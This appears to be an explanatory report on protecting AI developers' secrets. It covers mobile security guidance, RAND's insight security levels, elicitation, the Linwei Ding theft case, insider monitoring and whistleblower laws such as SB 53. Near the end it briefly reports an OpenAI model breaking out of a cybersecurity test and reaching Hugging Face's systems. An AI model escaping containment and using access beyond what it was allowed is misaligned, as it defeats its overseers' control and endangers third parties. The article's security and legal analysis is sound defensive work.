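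CISA published its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* on December 18, 2024. It wrote the guidance for senior officials and politicians but considered the advice suitable for everyone. CISA updated it on November 24, 2025, and in June 2026 the FBI and CISA were still referring readers to it. The update came with an alert about attacks on users of messaging apps, which listed zero-click exploits, malicious QR codes and impersonation of platforms such as Signal and WhatsApp, according to the National Law Review. According to the alert, as reproduced in DefendEdge's *Spyware Allows Cyber Threat Actors to Target Users of Messaging Applications*, the targeting "remains opportunistic" but seems to focus on high-value people. The two columns are therefore ends of a range, and an attacker can start with a cheap mass campaign and then spend money on the most interesting victims.

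CISA told highly targeted people to assume that someone could intercept or alter anything sent between their government or personal phones and the internet. The Salt Typhoon hackers were inside the carriers' equipment, so their victims could not find signs of the intrusion on their own phones or remove the hackers.

CISA's guidance recommends end-to-end encryption, which leaves anyone who intercepts a message with only scrambled data. Two weeks before its publication, CISA's Jeff Greene told reporters that "encryption is your friend," according to the law firm Cooley. The guidance gives Signal as an example and advises readers to check how much metadata an app collects. Using an app also keeps conversations out of the carrier's call records, although the carrier can still see that the phone exchanged data with the app's servers.

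Some phones can send messages unencrypted without making it obvious. An iPhone can send a message as an ordinary text when iMessage is unavailable, so CISA recommended turning off the setting that allows this. On Android phones, it recommended using RCS, the successor to ordinary text messages, only with end-to-end encryption enabled.

CISA called for FIDO, a login standard that works with a small hardware key or a passkey stored on a device. The hardware key creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each website. When the user logs in, the site sends a random challenge, the browser reports the site's real address, and the hardware key signs the challenge with the private key for that address. A fake site has a different address, so the attacker gets no signature that works on the real one. A six-digit code from an authenticator app doesn't prevent this attack, because the user can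 type the code into the fake site and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

CISA preferred hardware keys but accepted passkeys. The main drawback of hardware keys is that people lose them. If a user registers two keys, stores them separately, and has a 3 percent chance of losing each in a year, she has about a 0.1 percent chance of losing both (0.03² = 0.0009).

Text messages are unencrypted, so an intruder in the carrier's network can read login codes sent by SMS. An attacker can also trick the user into typing a code into a fake site. Adding a hardware key doesn't help much if the account still accepts SMS codes, since an attacker will choose the weaker method. CISA therefore told readers to turn off SMS codes on each account after setting up a better method. It acknowledged that some services fall back on text messages for account recovery and that users may be unable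 to prevent this.

Signal itself relies on a text message to register a phone number, so an intruder in the carrier's network might be able to take over the account of someone who follows CISA's advice and switches to Signal. Signal's registration lock removes most of this risk, so a high-value target should turn it on the same day they install Signal.

CISA's other measures cost less effort:

- A PIN on the account with the phone company makes it harder for an attacker to have her number moved to his SIM card. It doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the company's network.
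- A password manager gives every account a long, different password, so a password stolen from one site is useless on others.
- Weekly checks for updates close known holes, and newer phones have security hardware that updates can't add to old ones.
- A personal VPN moves the risk from the internet provider to the VPN company, which may be less trustworthy. CISA advised against using one, but made an exception for a VPN that an employer requires.
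- Lockdown Mode makes an iPhone harder to attack.

The 2025 version focuses more on account takeovers. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Warns of Rising Global Campaigns Targeting Secure Messaging Apps* (2025), it recommends removing unauthorized linked devices and not scanning unknown QR codes. Captain Compliance's *CISA’s Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*, a software vendor's summary, adds that users should confirm group invitations through a separate channel. These additions address a weakness in the original advice. Moving people from text messages to Signal protected them from intruders in the phone network, but it also gave attackers a reason to target their Signal accounts.

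### RAND's rules for sharing insights

CISA's guidance covers how an individual can protect their phone and accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably have to require of its staff to protect algorithmic insights. Each of their insight security levels includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main rules for communication | How a researcher could ask about a training recipe |
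|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No specific ban on messaging apps; the example company has an encrypted chat system that it manages and logs | On company chat |
| ISL2 | No sensitive insights in text messages, personal email or unmanaged messaging apps; the company manages every phone, laptop and tablet that opens systems with insights | On company chat, from a device the company manages |
| ISL3 | No personally owned devices for AI research, even through a VPN or remote desktop; restricted email on phones | On company chat, from the company's own device |
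| ISL4 | No storing or sharing of insights through any mobile messaging app; no personal electronics in certain research areas; remote work only from approved, fixed office locations | From a company computer in an approved office, or in a soundproofed room if the subject is extremely sensitive |
| ISL5 | No discussion of insights outside approved secure areas; no remote work on them | Inside the secure area |

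The step from ISL2 to ISL3 can benefit employees as well as the company. At ISL2, a researcher may be able to use her own phone for work if she lets the company manage it, with the power to erase it remotely. At ISL3, she needs a separate work phone, so the company has no reason to control her personal one. Separate devices would also have limited what the Iranian hackers could gain by moving to a target's personal computer, because it would hold no research. They could still have listened through its microphone, which is one reason to keep personal devices out of rooms where people discuss secrets.

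The heading of one ISL4 rule is misleading because it mentions only personal and unapproved devices, while the rule covers every mobile messaging app, including end-to-end encrypted ones. A company that relied on the heading might let staff discuss a recipe on Signal if they used company phones. ISL4 still allows some work on phones, since another measure requires any phone used for insight-related work to run in a hardened mode such as Lockdown Mode.

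At ISL5, a researcher who mentions a training technique to a colleague over dinner breaks the rules, even if both are allowed to know it. This rule makes sense for an idea that can be stated in one sentence, but it would end many of the casual conversations in which researchers get ideas. A company need not apply the same level to everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that defends its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

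### Why CISA recommends Signal and RAND restricts it

CISA recommends Signal, but RAND's rules restrict it. At ISL2 and ISL3, staff may not use it for sensitive insights unless the company manages it, and from ISL4 upward they may not use it for insights at all. The advice differs because CISA was comparing Signal with the ordinary calls and texts that officials were using while hackers were in the phone network, whereas RAND was comparing it with the in-house chat system of a company that also has managed devices and a security team.

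CISA allows for this difference in its document, acknowledging that organizations may already have secure communication platforms and telling readers to follow its advice where they don't. A footnote lists Microsoft Teams, Google Workspace, Slack and WebEx as examples, although a service like Slack can decrypt its customers' messages. Captain Compliance read the 2025 version as advice to add CISA's measures on top of these platforms. Either reading is compatible with RAND's rules, because a company can require hardware keys and frequent updates without moving its research discussions to Signal.

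Which system is safer depends on the adversary:

- Against an intruder in the phone network, Signal and company chat are both much better than texting, because both encrypt messages on their way to the server.
- Against someone who steals a login or a phone, managed chat has the advantage. The company can require a hardware key, look at the logs, and shut the thief out. If the same conversation took place on employees' private Signal accounts, the company could do none of this, and an employee who left for a rival would take her copy with her.
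- Against a break-in at the chat vendor, a dishonest administrator or the employer itself, Signal has the advantage, because none of them can read messages on its server.

A company already has its own training recipe, so hiding a discussion of the recipe from the company gains nothing. RAND's preference for managed systems is therefore sound for insights, but it would be a poor guide for an employee who wants to ask a friend whether she should hire a lawyer. RAND's rules don't forbid that conversation on Signal, provided she leaves out the technical details. At ISL4, she would have a stronger reason to avoid the company's systems, because the company would be monitoring the content and metadata of staff messages for suspicious patterns.

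A company could also run an end-to-end encrypted messenger on devices it manages. RAND's ban at ISL2 covers only unmanaged apps, so this arrangement would be acceptable at ISL2 and ISL3. The company would keep control of accounts and devices, and a break-in at the vendor would not expose message content. However, the company could not search messages centrally and would need another way to keep legally required records.

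### The US officials' Signal chat

In March 2025, three months after CISA recommended encrypted apps to senior officials, some of the most senior used Signal to discuss airstrikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The editor in chief of *The Atlantic* then revealed that another participant had added him to the chat. In a report published on December 4, 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "did not comply" with the department's policy in his use of the app (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use*).

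Signal encrypted every message correctly and delivered it to the editor, whose phone was a legitimate participant. If the officials had compared safety numbers with him, the numbers would have matched. Only a person who checked whether everyone on the member list belonged there could have caught the mistake.

The inspector general found several other problems that encryption can't fix:

- **The content.** Hegseth sent the number of aircraft and the times of their strikes two to four hours in advance, according to PBS's *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal*.
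- **The device.** He used his personal phone for official business, which department policy did not allow, as CBS News' *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth's Signal chat violated regulations, could have endangered troops* reported.
- **The audience.** He sent the information to two Signal groups, and the recipients included his wife and brother, according to OPB's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025).

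The chat also left poor records. An Associated Press report in the Salina Post (2025) cites a person familiar with the findings, who said Hegseth could supply only a handful of his messages. Investigators had to rely on the screenshots *The Atlantic* had published.

FactCheck.org pointed out in *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not ‘Total Exoneration’ for Hegseth* (2025) that the inspector general found the messages had put the mission and American pilots at risk. Hegseth had called the result a "total exoneration," and he did have the authority to declassify the information. The finding of risk doesn't show that a foreign government read the chat. AI companies could also confuse permission with safety. A chief executive may be entitled to tell anyone about a new training method, but a rival who overhears will learn just as much as from an unauthorized disclosure.

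A managed system that admitted only people in the department's directory would probably have kept the editor out. But many companies let outsiders into their chat systems as guests or through shared channels, so their staff would still have to check the member list. Banning other apps is not enough either. The inspector general criticized the use of unapproved apps and devices across the Defense Department, so Hegseth was not the only person to ignore the rules. An AI developer that wants its staff to stay off Signal should make sure the approved system works when an engineer needs to reach a colleague late at night.

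### Three employees, three threat models

A product engineer who designs buttons for a chatbot app and has no access to weights or training methods can mostly follow the consumer model. She should use a hardware key, a password manager and Signal's registration lock, which all take little effort. She can keep her linked laptop, her cloud backup and a phone number that old friends can find. She probably doesn't need Lockdown Mode, which breaks some websites. Company chat is still the sensible place for her work messages, even though RAND's ban on unmanaged apps covers only sensitive insights, which she doesn't handle.

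This changes if her account can open more than her job requires. At a company where everyone who can see the code can also see how the models are trained, a spy would value her login almost as much as a researcher's, and she may be less careful with it. Removing the access she doesn't need would be cheaper than giving her Lockdown Mode, a second phone and a slow account recovery process.

A researcher who can access the model weights should assume that a capable group is targeting her. She needs a company phone for work and a private phone with no work on it, and should probably use Lockdown Mode on both. On the private phone, she should hide her number, turn on the registration lock and link no other devices. If a colleague sends her an unexpected file or asks for a code, she should call him before she responds, even if they have messaged each other for years.

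Her threat model also includes her family. The FBI's warning about fake draft articles covered relatives and acquaintances, and a partner's phone may reveal when she travels and where she stays. Her employer can't and shouldn't manage her partner's phone, but it can offer the family hardware keys and someone to call when a message looks odd.

The head of security may have less access to the weights than the researcher, but an attacker who reads her messages can learn where the defenses are weak and whether the company has noticed an intruder. She can reduce the damage from a stolen account by keeping the list of unfixed weaknesses in a restricted system instead of her chats. She would be wise to apply RAND's strictest rules to conversations about how the company guards its weights, and to have those conversations in an approved room.

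An attacker could also impersonate the head of security. An engineer who gets a message in her name asking for a login code is likely to send it. The company therefore needs a rule that she never asks for codes, and that staff check any urgent request from her by calling a number they already have. The rule has to apply even when she really is in a hurry, because otherwise an attacker will get around it by faking urgency.

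Unlike the researcher, she can't ignore strangers, because some of them are reporting real flaws. If her team monitors a public address for those reports, she can close her own accounts to people she doesn't know. She also has to guard against a colleague who administers the company's systems, a threat the other two can mostly leave to her. If she suspects such a colleague, company chat is the wrong place to discuss it, because he may be able to read the messages. An end-to-end encrypted messenger that he doesn't administer is safer for that conversation than the managed system she recommends to everyone else.

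## How does sensitive information leave through staff?

A researcher with a hardware key, a locked-down phone and no linked devices can still tell a stranger something valuable in conversation. She may do so by accident or because the stranger steered her into it. She may also do it deliberately, to help a rival or a foreign government, or to inform the public through a journalist. These cases need different remedies, even though the damage can be the same.

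| | What the employee wants | What the recipient does | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental remark | To have a normal conversation | Happens to be listening | Clear rules about what is public, and an easy way to report a slip |
| Elicitation | To be helpful, or to be right | Steers the conversation and hides the reason | Knowing the technique, and comparing notes with colleagues |
| Theft | Money, a better job, loyalty to a cause, or revenge | Often offers a reward or applies pressure | Limited access, records of file transfers, and quick investigation |
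| Leak to the press | To expose something or win an internal dispute | Publishes it | Ways to raise concerns internally that staff trust |

A company that treats every disclosure as theft will probably hear about fewer accidental ones. If an engineer expects to lose her job for mentioning a project at a party, she won't tell the security team, so they can't find out who was listening.

### Why did RAND's experts worry most about people?

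RAND's experts ranked human intelligence as their highest concern and rated it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The category covers bribery, extortion, seduction, getting a spy hired, elicitation, and what former employees remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attributed the ranking mainly to employees who let something slip in casual conversations, conference presentations and social situations, where technical controls alone can't prevent leaks.

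This means a company could screen its staff for foreign agents and still miss most of what worried the experts. It also explains why amateurs scored so highly, since anyone can buy a conference ticket. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that the same training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its developers' heads, so protecting the code and the document doesn't stop the developers from revealing what they know.

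### How does elicitation work?

Elicitation means getting information out of someone in conversation without revealing that purpose. Suppose Elena, who works on training data at an AI developer, has just presented one of her company's published papers. A man who introduces himself as a university researcher joins her in the coffee line.

1. He praises the talk and asks something that the paper already answers. Elena gets used to answering him.
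2. He complains that his group's training runs keep failing when they use less precise numbers to save memory. She sympathizes, and mentions that her team had the same trouble until the spring. He now knows that her company uses this method and has made it work.
3. He claims that big companies improve their models only by buying more chips. She corrects him: her team's last improvement needed no new chips.
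4. He confides that his group deleted half its data and got a better model, which may not be true. She replies that the order of the data matters more than the amount.
5. He asks whether she is staying for the weekend. She can't, because a big training run finishes on Monday.
6. He asks where to eat, so that what she remembers later is recommending a noodle restaurant.

None of Elena's answers would look secret in a transcript. But suppose a rival has 16 theories about how her company cut its training costs, and her answers in steps 2, 3 and 4 each rule out half of those remaining. The rival is left with two theories and can test both. It also knows roughly when to expect the next model.

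The man asked few direct questions about her work. He relied on her wish to sympathize, to correct a mistake and to share a confidence in return for his, all good habits in a researcher. He could also have asked three colleagues one question each, and none of them would have noticed a pattern. If staff send the security team a short note after each conference, the team may notice that three people met the same curious researcher.

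Elena can't tell whether he is a spy, and most people who ask such things are probably just interested. Her rule should therefore depend on the information and not on who is asking. She can discuss what is in the paper and say that she can't go into the rest. The drawback is that unpublished hints are part of what makes conferences useful, and her company will hear fewer of them if its own staff offer none.

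### How do foreign services and rivals recruit staff?

An intelligence service may try to recruit an employee who has access to sensitive information. Typically, someone posing as a consultant or headhunter learns what she wants or fears, then offers her a harmless paid task, such as summarizing published research. The requests gradually become more sensitive, and the money she has already accepted makes it harder for her to refuse or to tell her employer.

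The best time to stop this kind of leak is at the first request for information, when the employee has done nothing wrong. A company can make that easier by asking staff to report paid consulting and unusual job offers, and by not treating the report as suspicious.

Governments also recruit openly. China sponsors talent programs that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space in exchange for bringing their knowledge to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who applied to one of these programs.

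### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential files about them. According to the indictment, he uploaded such files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 until May 2, 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would have helped a thief build computers for training AI models, though they would not have given him a trained model.

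The number of files grew as the case went on. Prosecutors alleged more than 500 in March 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, and more than 1,000 a year later. The evidence at trial concerned more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports 14,000 pages in total, 105 of which contained trade secrets. The figures of 2,000 and 105 conflict if both count pages, but they would be consistent if 105 is a number of documents averaging about 20 pages each.

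Google had many of the controls that a security team would ask for, including mandatory two-factor logins, records of file transfers, and a data-loss prevention system, which watches for confidential material leaving the network. According to the indictment, it also restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work involved them, although Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many employees and contractors could open much of the material. Ding allegedly copied text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A thousand files over 346 days is about three a day, a pace unlikely to stand out in a busy engineer's work.

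The 2024 announcement described this as evading Google's data-loss prevention. The later indictment says only that it helped him avoid "immediate detection." The difference matters because Google had a record of the uploads all along but no reason to look at them.

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and did not plan to leave Google. On December 8, he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the earlier uploads or the company he had founded in China.

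Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of that company. Google then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. Security footage showed that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at his US office while he was in China.

The affidavit seems to have done more harm than good. According to the trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. That puts the download after December 12, and so after he had sworn that he had deleted everything. If Google had searched his full history when it caught the first upload, it could have found the rest three weeks earlier, before that download. The FBI searched his home on January 6, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

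In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20 but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not prove such knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding was copying the files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The timing probably hurt the prosecution, since Ding applied to the talent program only in late 2023.

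On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, more than the zero to six months the sentencing guidelines recommended. He also ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reported $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

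At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen. In his August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The August description is more worrying for security teams, because it means that a company with Google's resources took 19 months to discover a poorly executed theft.

### xAI's suits over departing engineers

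Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. In a separate suit, it accused OpenAI of hiring away several employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

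One engineer allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and OpenAI later withdrew its job offer to him. Another employee allegedly copied a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed the company's plans. According to Courthouse News, Lin also wrote that two of the employees had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted messaging app around the time they took files.

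These are allegations, and the court did not find that anyone stole anything. When a court decides whether to dismiss a suit, it generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Lin concluded that they would not, because possessing a trade secret is not by itself misappropriation. The use of an encrypted app is weak evidence of a plan to steal code, because two people might also use one to hide a job search from their employer.

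xAI's revised complaint concentrated on how OpenAI had interviewed an engineer named Xuechen Li. In June, Lin dismissed the suit for good. She found no evidence that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal trade secrets or that its staff knew he had revealed any, according to Konduparty (2026). OpenAI denied wanting or having xAI's secrets and said that Li never worked there. Lin regarded asking about past projects as a routine part of hiring, and reasoned that treating it as misconduct could expose any employer to a lawsuit for asking about a candidate's previous work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

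Her reasoning makes sense for hiring, but it doesn't protect a company's secrets. A job interview resembles Elena's conversation at the conference, except that the candidate has a strong reason to impress. Even a well-meaning interviewer may hear how a rival trains its models. A former employer can rarely prove what was said, so it depends on the candidate to know where to stop. Before an engineer leaves, her manager could review her projects with her and agree on what she may describe in interviews, although many people will already have interviewed by the time they resign.

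### What can each control detect?

| Control | What sets it off | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-loss prevention | Confidential text or files leaving a laptop or the network | A changed format, a photo of the screen, or a route that the software doesn't watch |
| Behavioral monitoring | Activity that is unusual for the person or the job | Slow copying that looks like normal work |
| Document fingerprinting | Marked or recognizable text turning up where it shouldn't | Retyping the main points in other words |
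| Offboarding checks | A resignation | Copies that left no record, and anything the person remembers |

**Data-loss prevention** checks outgoing material against rules, which may look for a label on the file or names from a list of projects. It works best against people who are careless or in a hurry. Someone who knows the rules can often change the material until it no longer matches.

**Behavioral monitoring** checks for inconsistencies in staff activity. Google's security team received an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Ding's colleague scanned his badge to hide his absence. If Ding had logged in from China on those days without disguising his location, the scans would have created this mismatch. The indictment mentions no such alert.

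As with spyware tests, most alarms are likely to be false. Software that wrongly flags 1 percent of a company's 3,000 staff each month produces about 360 false alarms a year, and each one means investigating an innocent colleague.

**Document fingerprinting** covers two methods. In one, software stores a short code calculated from each passage of a document and looks for the same codes in outgoing files. Turning a document into a PDF changes the file but not the words, so software that compares passages might have recognized Ding's PDFs, whereas software that compares whole files would not. In the other method, every reader gets a slightly different copy. If a document has ten places where either of two wordings would do, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible versions, enough to identify any of a thousand readers from one leaked copy. However, someone else may have taken that copy using the reader's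 login.

**Offboarding checks** end a departing employee's access, recover her devices and review what she has copied. The review has to cover more than the last few months. Ding's main uploads stopped eight months before his last day at Google, so a review of his final 90 days would have found only the upload that Google already knew about.

None of these controls would detect a hidden microphone, such as the audio recorder that the Justice Department accuses an OpenAI engineer of leaving in a conference room. They also can't detect an idea that someone remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that made language models much more useful. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly.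 Anyone who learned this method before it was published could have left with it in memory, without moving a file or causing an unusual login, and there would have been no document to mark. A rival's use of the idea would also have been little evidence of a leak, because the rival could have thought of it independently.

A company can still limit how many people learn an idea by dividing information into compartments. It can also move someone who has resigned to less sensitive work, so that what she remembers is a few months old when she starts her next job. The delay helps protect an insight that gives an edge for weeks, but not one that stays valuable for years. Beyond that, the company depends on its former employees' honesty and goodwill toward it.

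### Leak investigations and the cost of monitoring

A leak to the press often starts with a worry that someone inside the company could have dealt with. The leaker may be trying to warn the public or damage a colleague, and the company may not know which when it starts looking for them. The law sometimes protects people who report dangers.

Investigators usually begin with the people who could open what leaked. Suppose three documents leak from a company with 2,000 employees, and a different, random tenth of the staff could open each one. The chance that an innocent employee could open all three is 0.1^3, or one in 1,000, so about two innocent people would look as suspicious as the leaker. But access is not random, and if the documents come from the same project, the same 200 people could probably open all three, and 199 of them are innocent. To narrow the list, investigators will want to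 read employees' messages, where they will also see complaints about managers, questions to lawyers and worries about safety.

The public evidence about such investigations at AI developers is thin and one-sided. The main examples are OpenAI's disputed firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and its firing of three researchers, at least two of them safety staff, in October 2026. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give safety staff a reason to be careful about what they write down. They don't show how many people have kept quiet as a result, because unraised concerns leave no record. A company could get some idea by counting the concerns staff raise each quarter and running an anonymous survey before and after it expands its monitoring.

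The trade-off depends on numbers that nobody has published, but a made-up example shows which ones matter. Suppose that a company faces one attempted theft every two years, and that reading staff messages raises its chance of stopping a theft from 20 to 50 percent. It would then stop an average of 0.15 more thefts a year. Suppose also that staff would normally raise 40 safety concerns a year in writing, and that one in ten goes unreported because of the monitoring. The company would lose four warnings a year, or about 27 for each additional theft it prevents. Monitoring might be worthwhile if most of those warnings are minor and the theft would be of a major insight, but it would be a terrible choice if even one lost warning concerned a model that was about to cause serious harm.

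The Ding case suggests that companies can avoid much of this trade-off. File transfer logs, door badge records and security footage exposed him, and Google also learned about his presentation in Beijing. The indictment does not describe anyone reading his private conversations. Google would have benefited more from acting sooner on the records it had than from collecting more. This is only one case, and a thief recruited and instructed through workplace chat would leave different traces. But it supports monitoring the movement of sensitive files closely and reading messages rarely.

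A company could require investigators to name a specific incident before they read anyone's messages, and to get approval from someone outside both the security team and the suspect's management. It could record every search and have a board committee review the records for signs that managers were looking for critics. It could also exclude from searches the channels that staff use to report safety concerns. Those channels would be a poor place to pass secrets to a rival, since only people who work for the company read them, though a thief might still try to hide there.

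## Which disclosures about safety does the law protect?

Suppose Maya, an engineer at a large AI developer in California, writes this message: "One administrator can copy our model weights without anyone's approval, but executives told the board that it takes two." If she sends it to the head of security, she is doing her job. If she sends it to California's attorney general, the law may forbid the company from punishing her. If she sends it to a journalist, she has probably breached her confidentiality agreement, and US law gives her little protection if the company fires her.

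A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether Maya's message qualifies depends on what it is about, who receives it and how good her reasons are for believing it. A reasonable belief is usually enough, even if it turns out to be wrong because the storage system has a second safeguard that nobody told her about.

The US law that fits her best is California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. FindLaw reproduces the whistleblower section. The table compares SB 53 with four other rules and a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

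| Rule | Who is covered | What counts | Allowed recipients | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Covered employees" of frontier developers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem | No |
| California's general whistleblower law (Labor Code 1102.5) | Any employee | A violation of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, a manager, or an employee who can investigate or fix the problem | No |
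| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; a court, under seal | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the SEC, the US financial markets regulator | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learned of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The employer's internal channel or a public authority | Yes, under strict conditions |
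| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security lapse that could allow theft, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can act | No |

### Can Maya report the weight storage?

Maya's best argument is that her company has broken SB 53. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect model weights, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If Maya's company promised that two people would approve every copy of the weights, and one person can make a copy alone, she has reasonable cause to believe it is violating the law.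 An employee in any job can report that, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

If the framework promises only "appropriate access controls," Maya may have no violation to report. She would then have to report the danger itself, and SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. An engineer who secures the weights has a good claim to coverage, but a product engineer who happens to find the same flaw probably doesn't. The Institute for Law & AI considers the definition ambiguous, so some staff can't know in advance whether the law protects them. This section doesn't protect contractors, because the legislature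 removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

The danger must also be catastrophic, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers risks from how a developer stores a model, which helps Maya, but she would have to connect the storage flaw to what a thief might do with the weights.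 A theft that only cost the company several billion dollars in lost advantage would not qualify.

It is harder to say how much it matters that executives misinformed the board. SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who repeated an outdated slide might be exempt. A presentation to the company's own directors also might not count as a statement by the company.

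Maya's permission to reveal trade secrets comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016, not from SB 53 itself. The act gives her immunity from state and federal trade-secret claims if she tells a government official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Before SB 53, an engineer worried about weak storage might have had no violation to suspect, so the immunity would have been little use to her. The immunity also doesn't excuse unlawful access, so Maya can describe what she sees in her own work but can't break into a restricted folder to prove it.

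If executives gave investors the same false assurance that they gave the board, they may have violated securities law, and an SEC rule bars the company from using a confidentiality agreement to stop Maya from telling the SEC. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. But the SEC program's protection against retaliation won't cover Maya until she reports to the SEC, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it doesn't cover people who have complained only to their employer.

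The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so a colleague of Maya's in Paris or Dublin could report the weak storage as a breach. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026. The directive works through each member state's law, so Maya probably could not use it against her employer in California.

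It is the only rule in the table that can protect disclosure to the press. In general, a person must first have reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the company, and received no appropriate response within the time limit, normally three months. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company. Badly protected weights might count as an imminent danger if a thief were already trying to copy them, but the case would be weaker for a flaw that had gone unnoticed for a year.

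### What would the federal bill change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover Maya's report, which closely fits the bill's definition of an "AI security vulnerability": any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Her report would not need to involve a broken promise in a published framework or a threat to 50 lives. She could take it to a regulator or a member of Congress. If the company fired her for it, she could win back her job and twice her lost pay. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill requires reasonable belief, which is stricter because an honest person can believe something for bad reasons.

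*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap in present law with the case of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen the danger and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. No federal whistleblower law gives private-sector workers general protection for reporting dangers, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 might not have helped either, because a break-in at one company could easily do less than $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, she would need to reasonably believe that her employer was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

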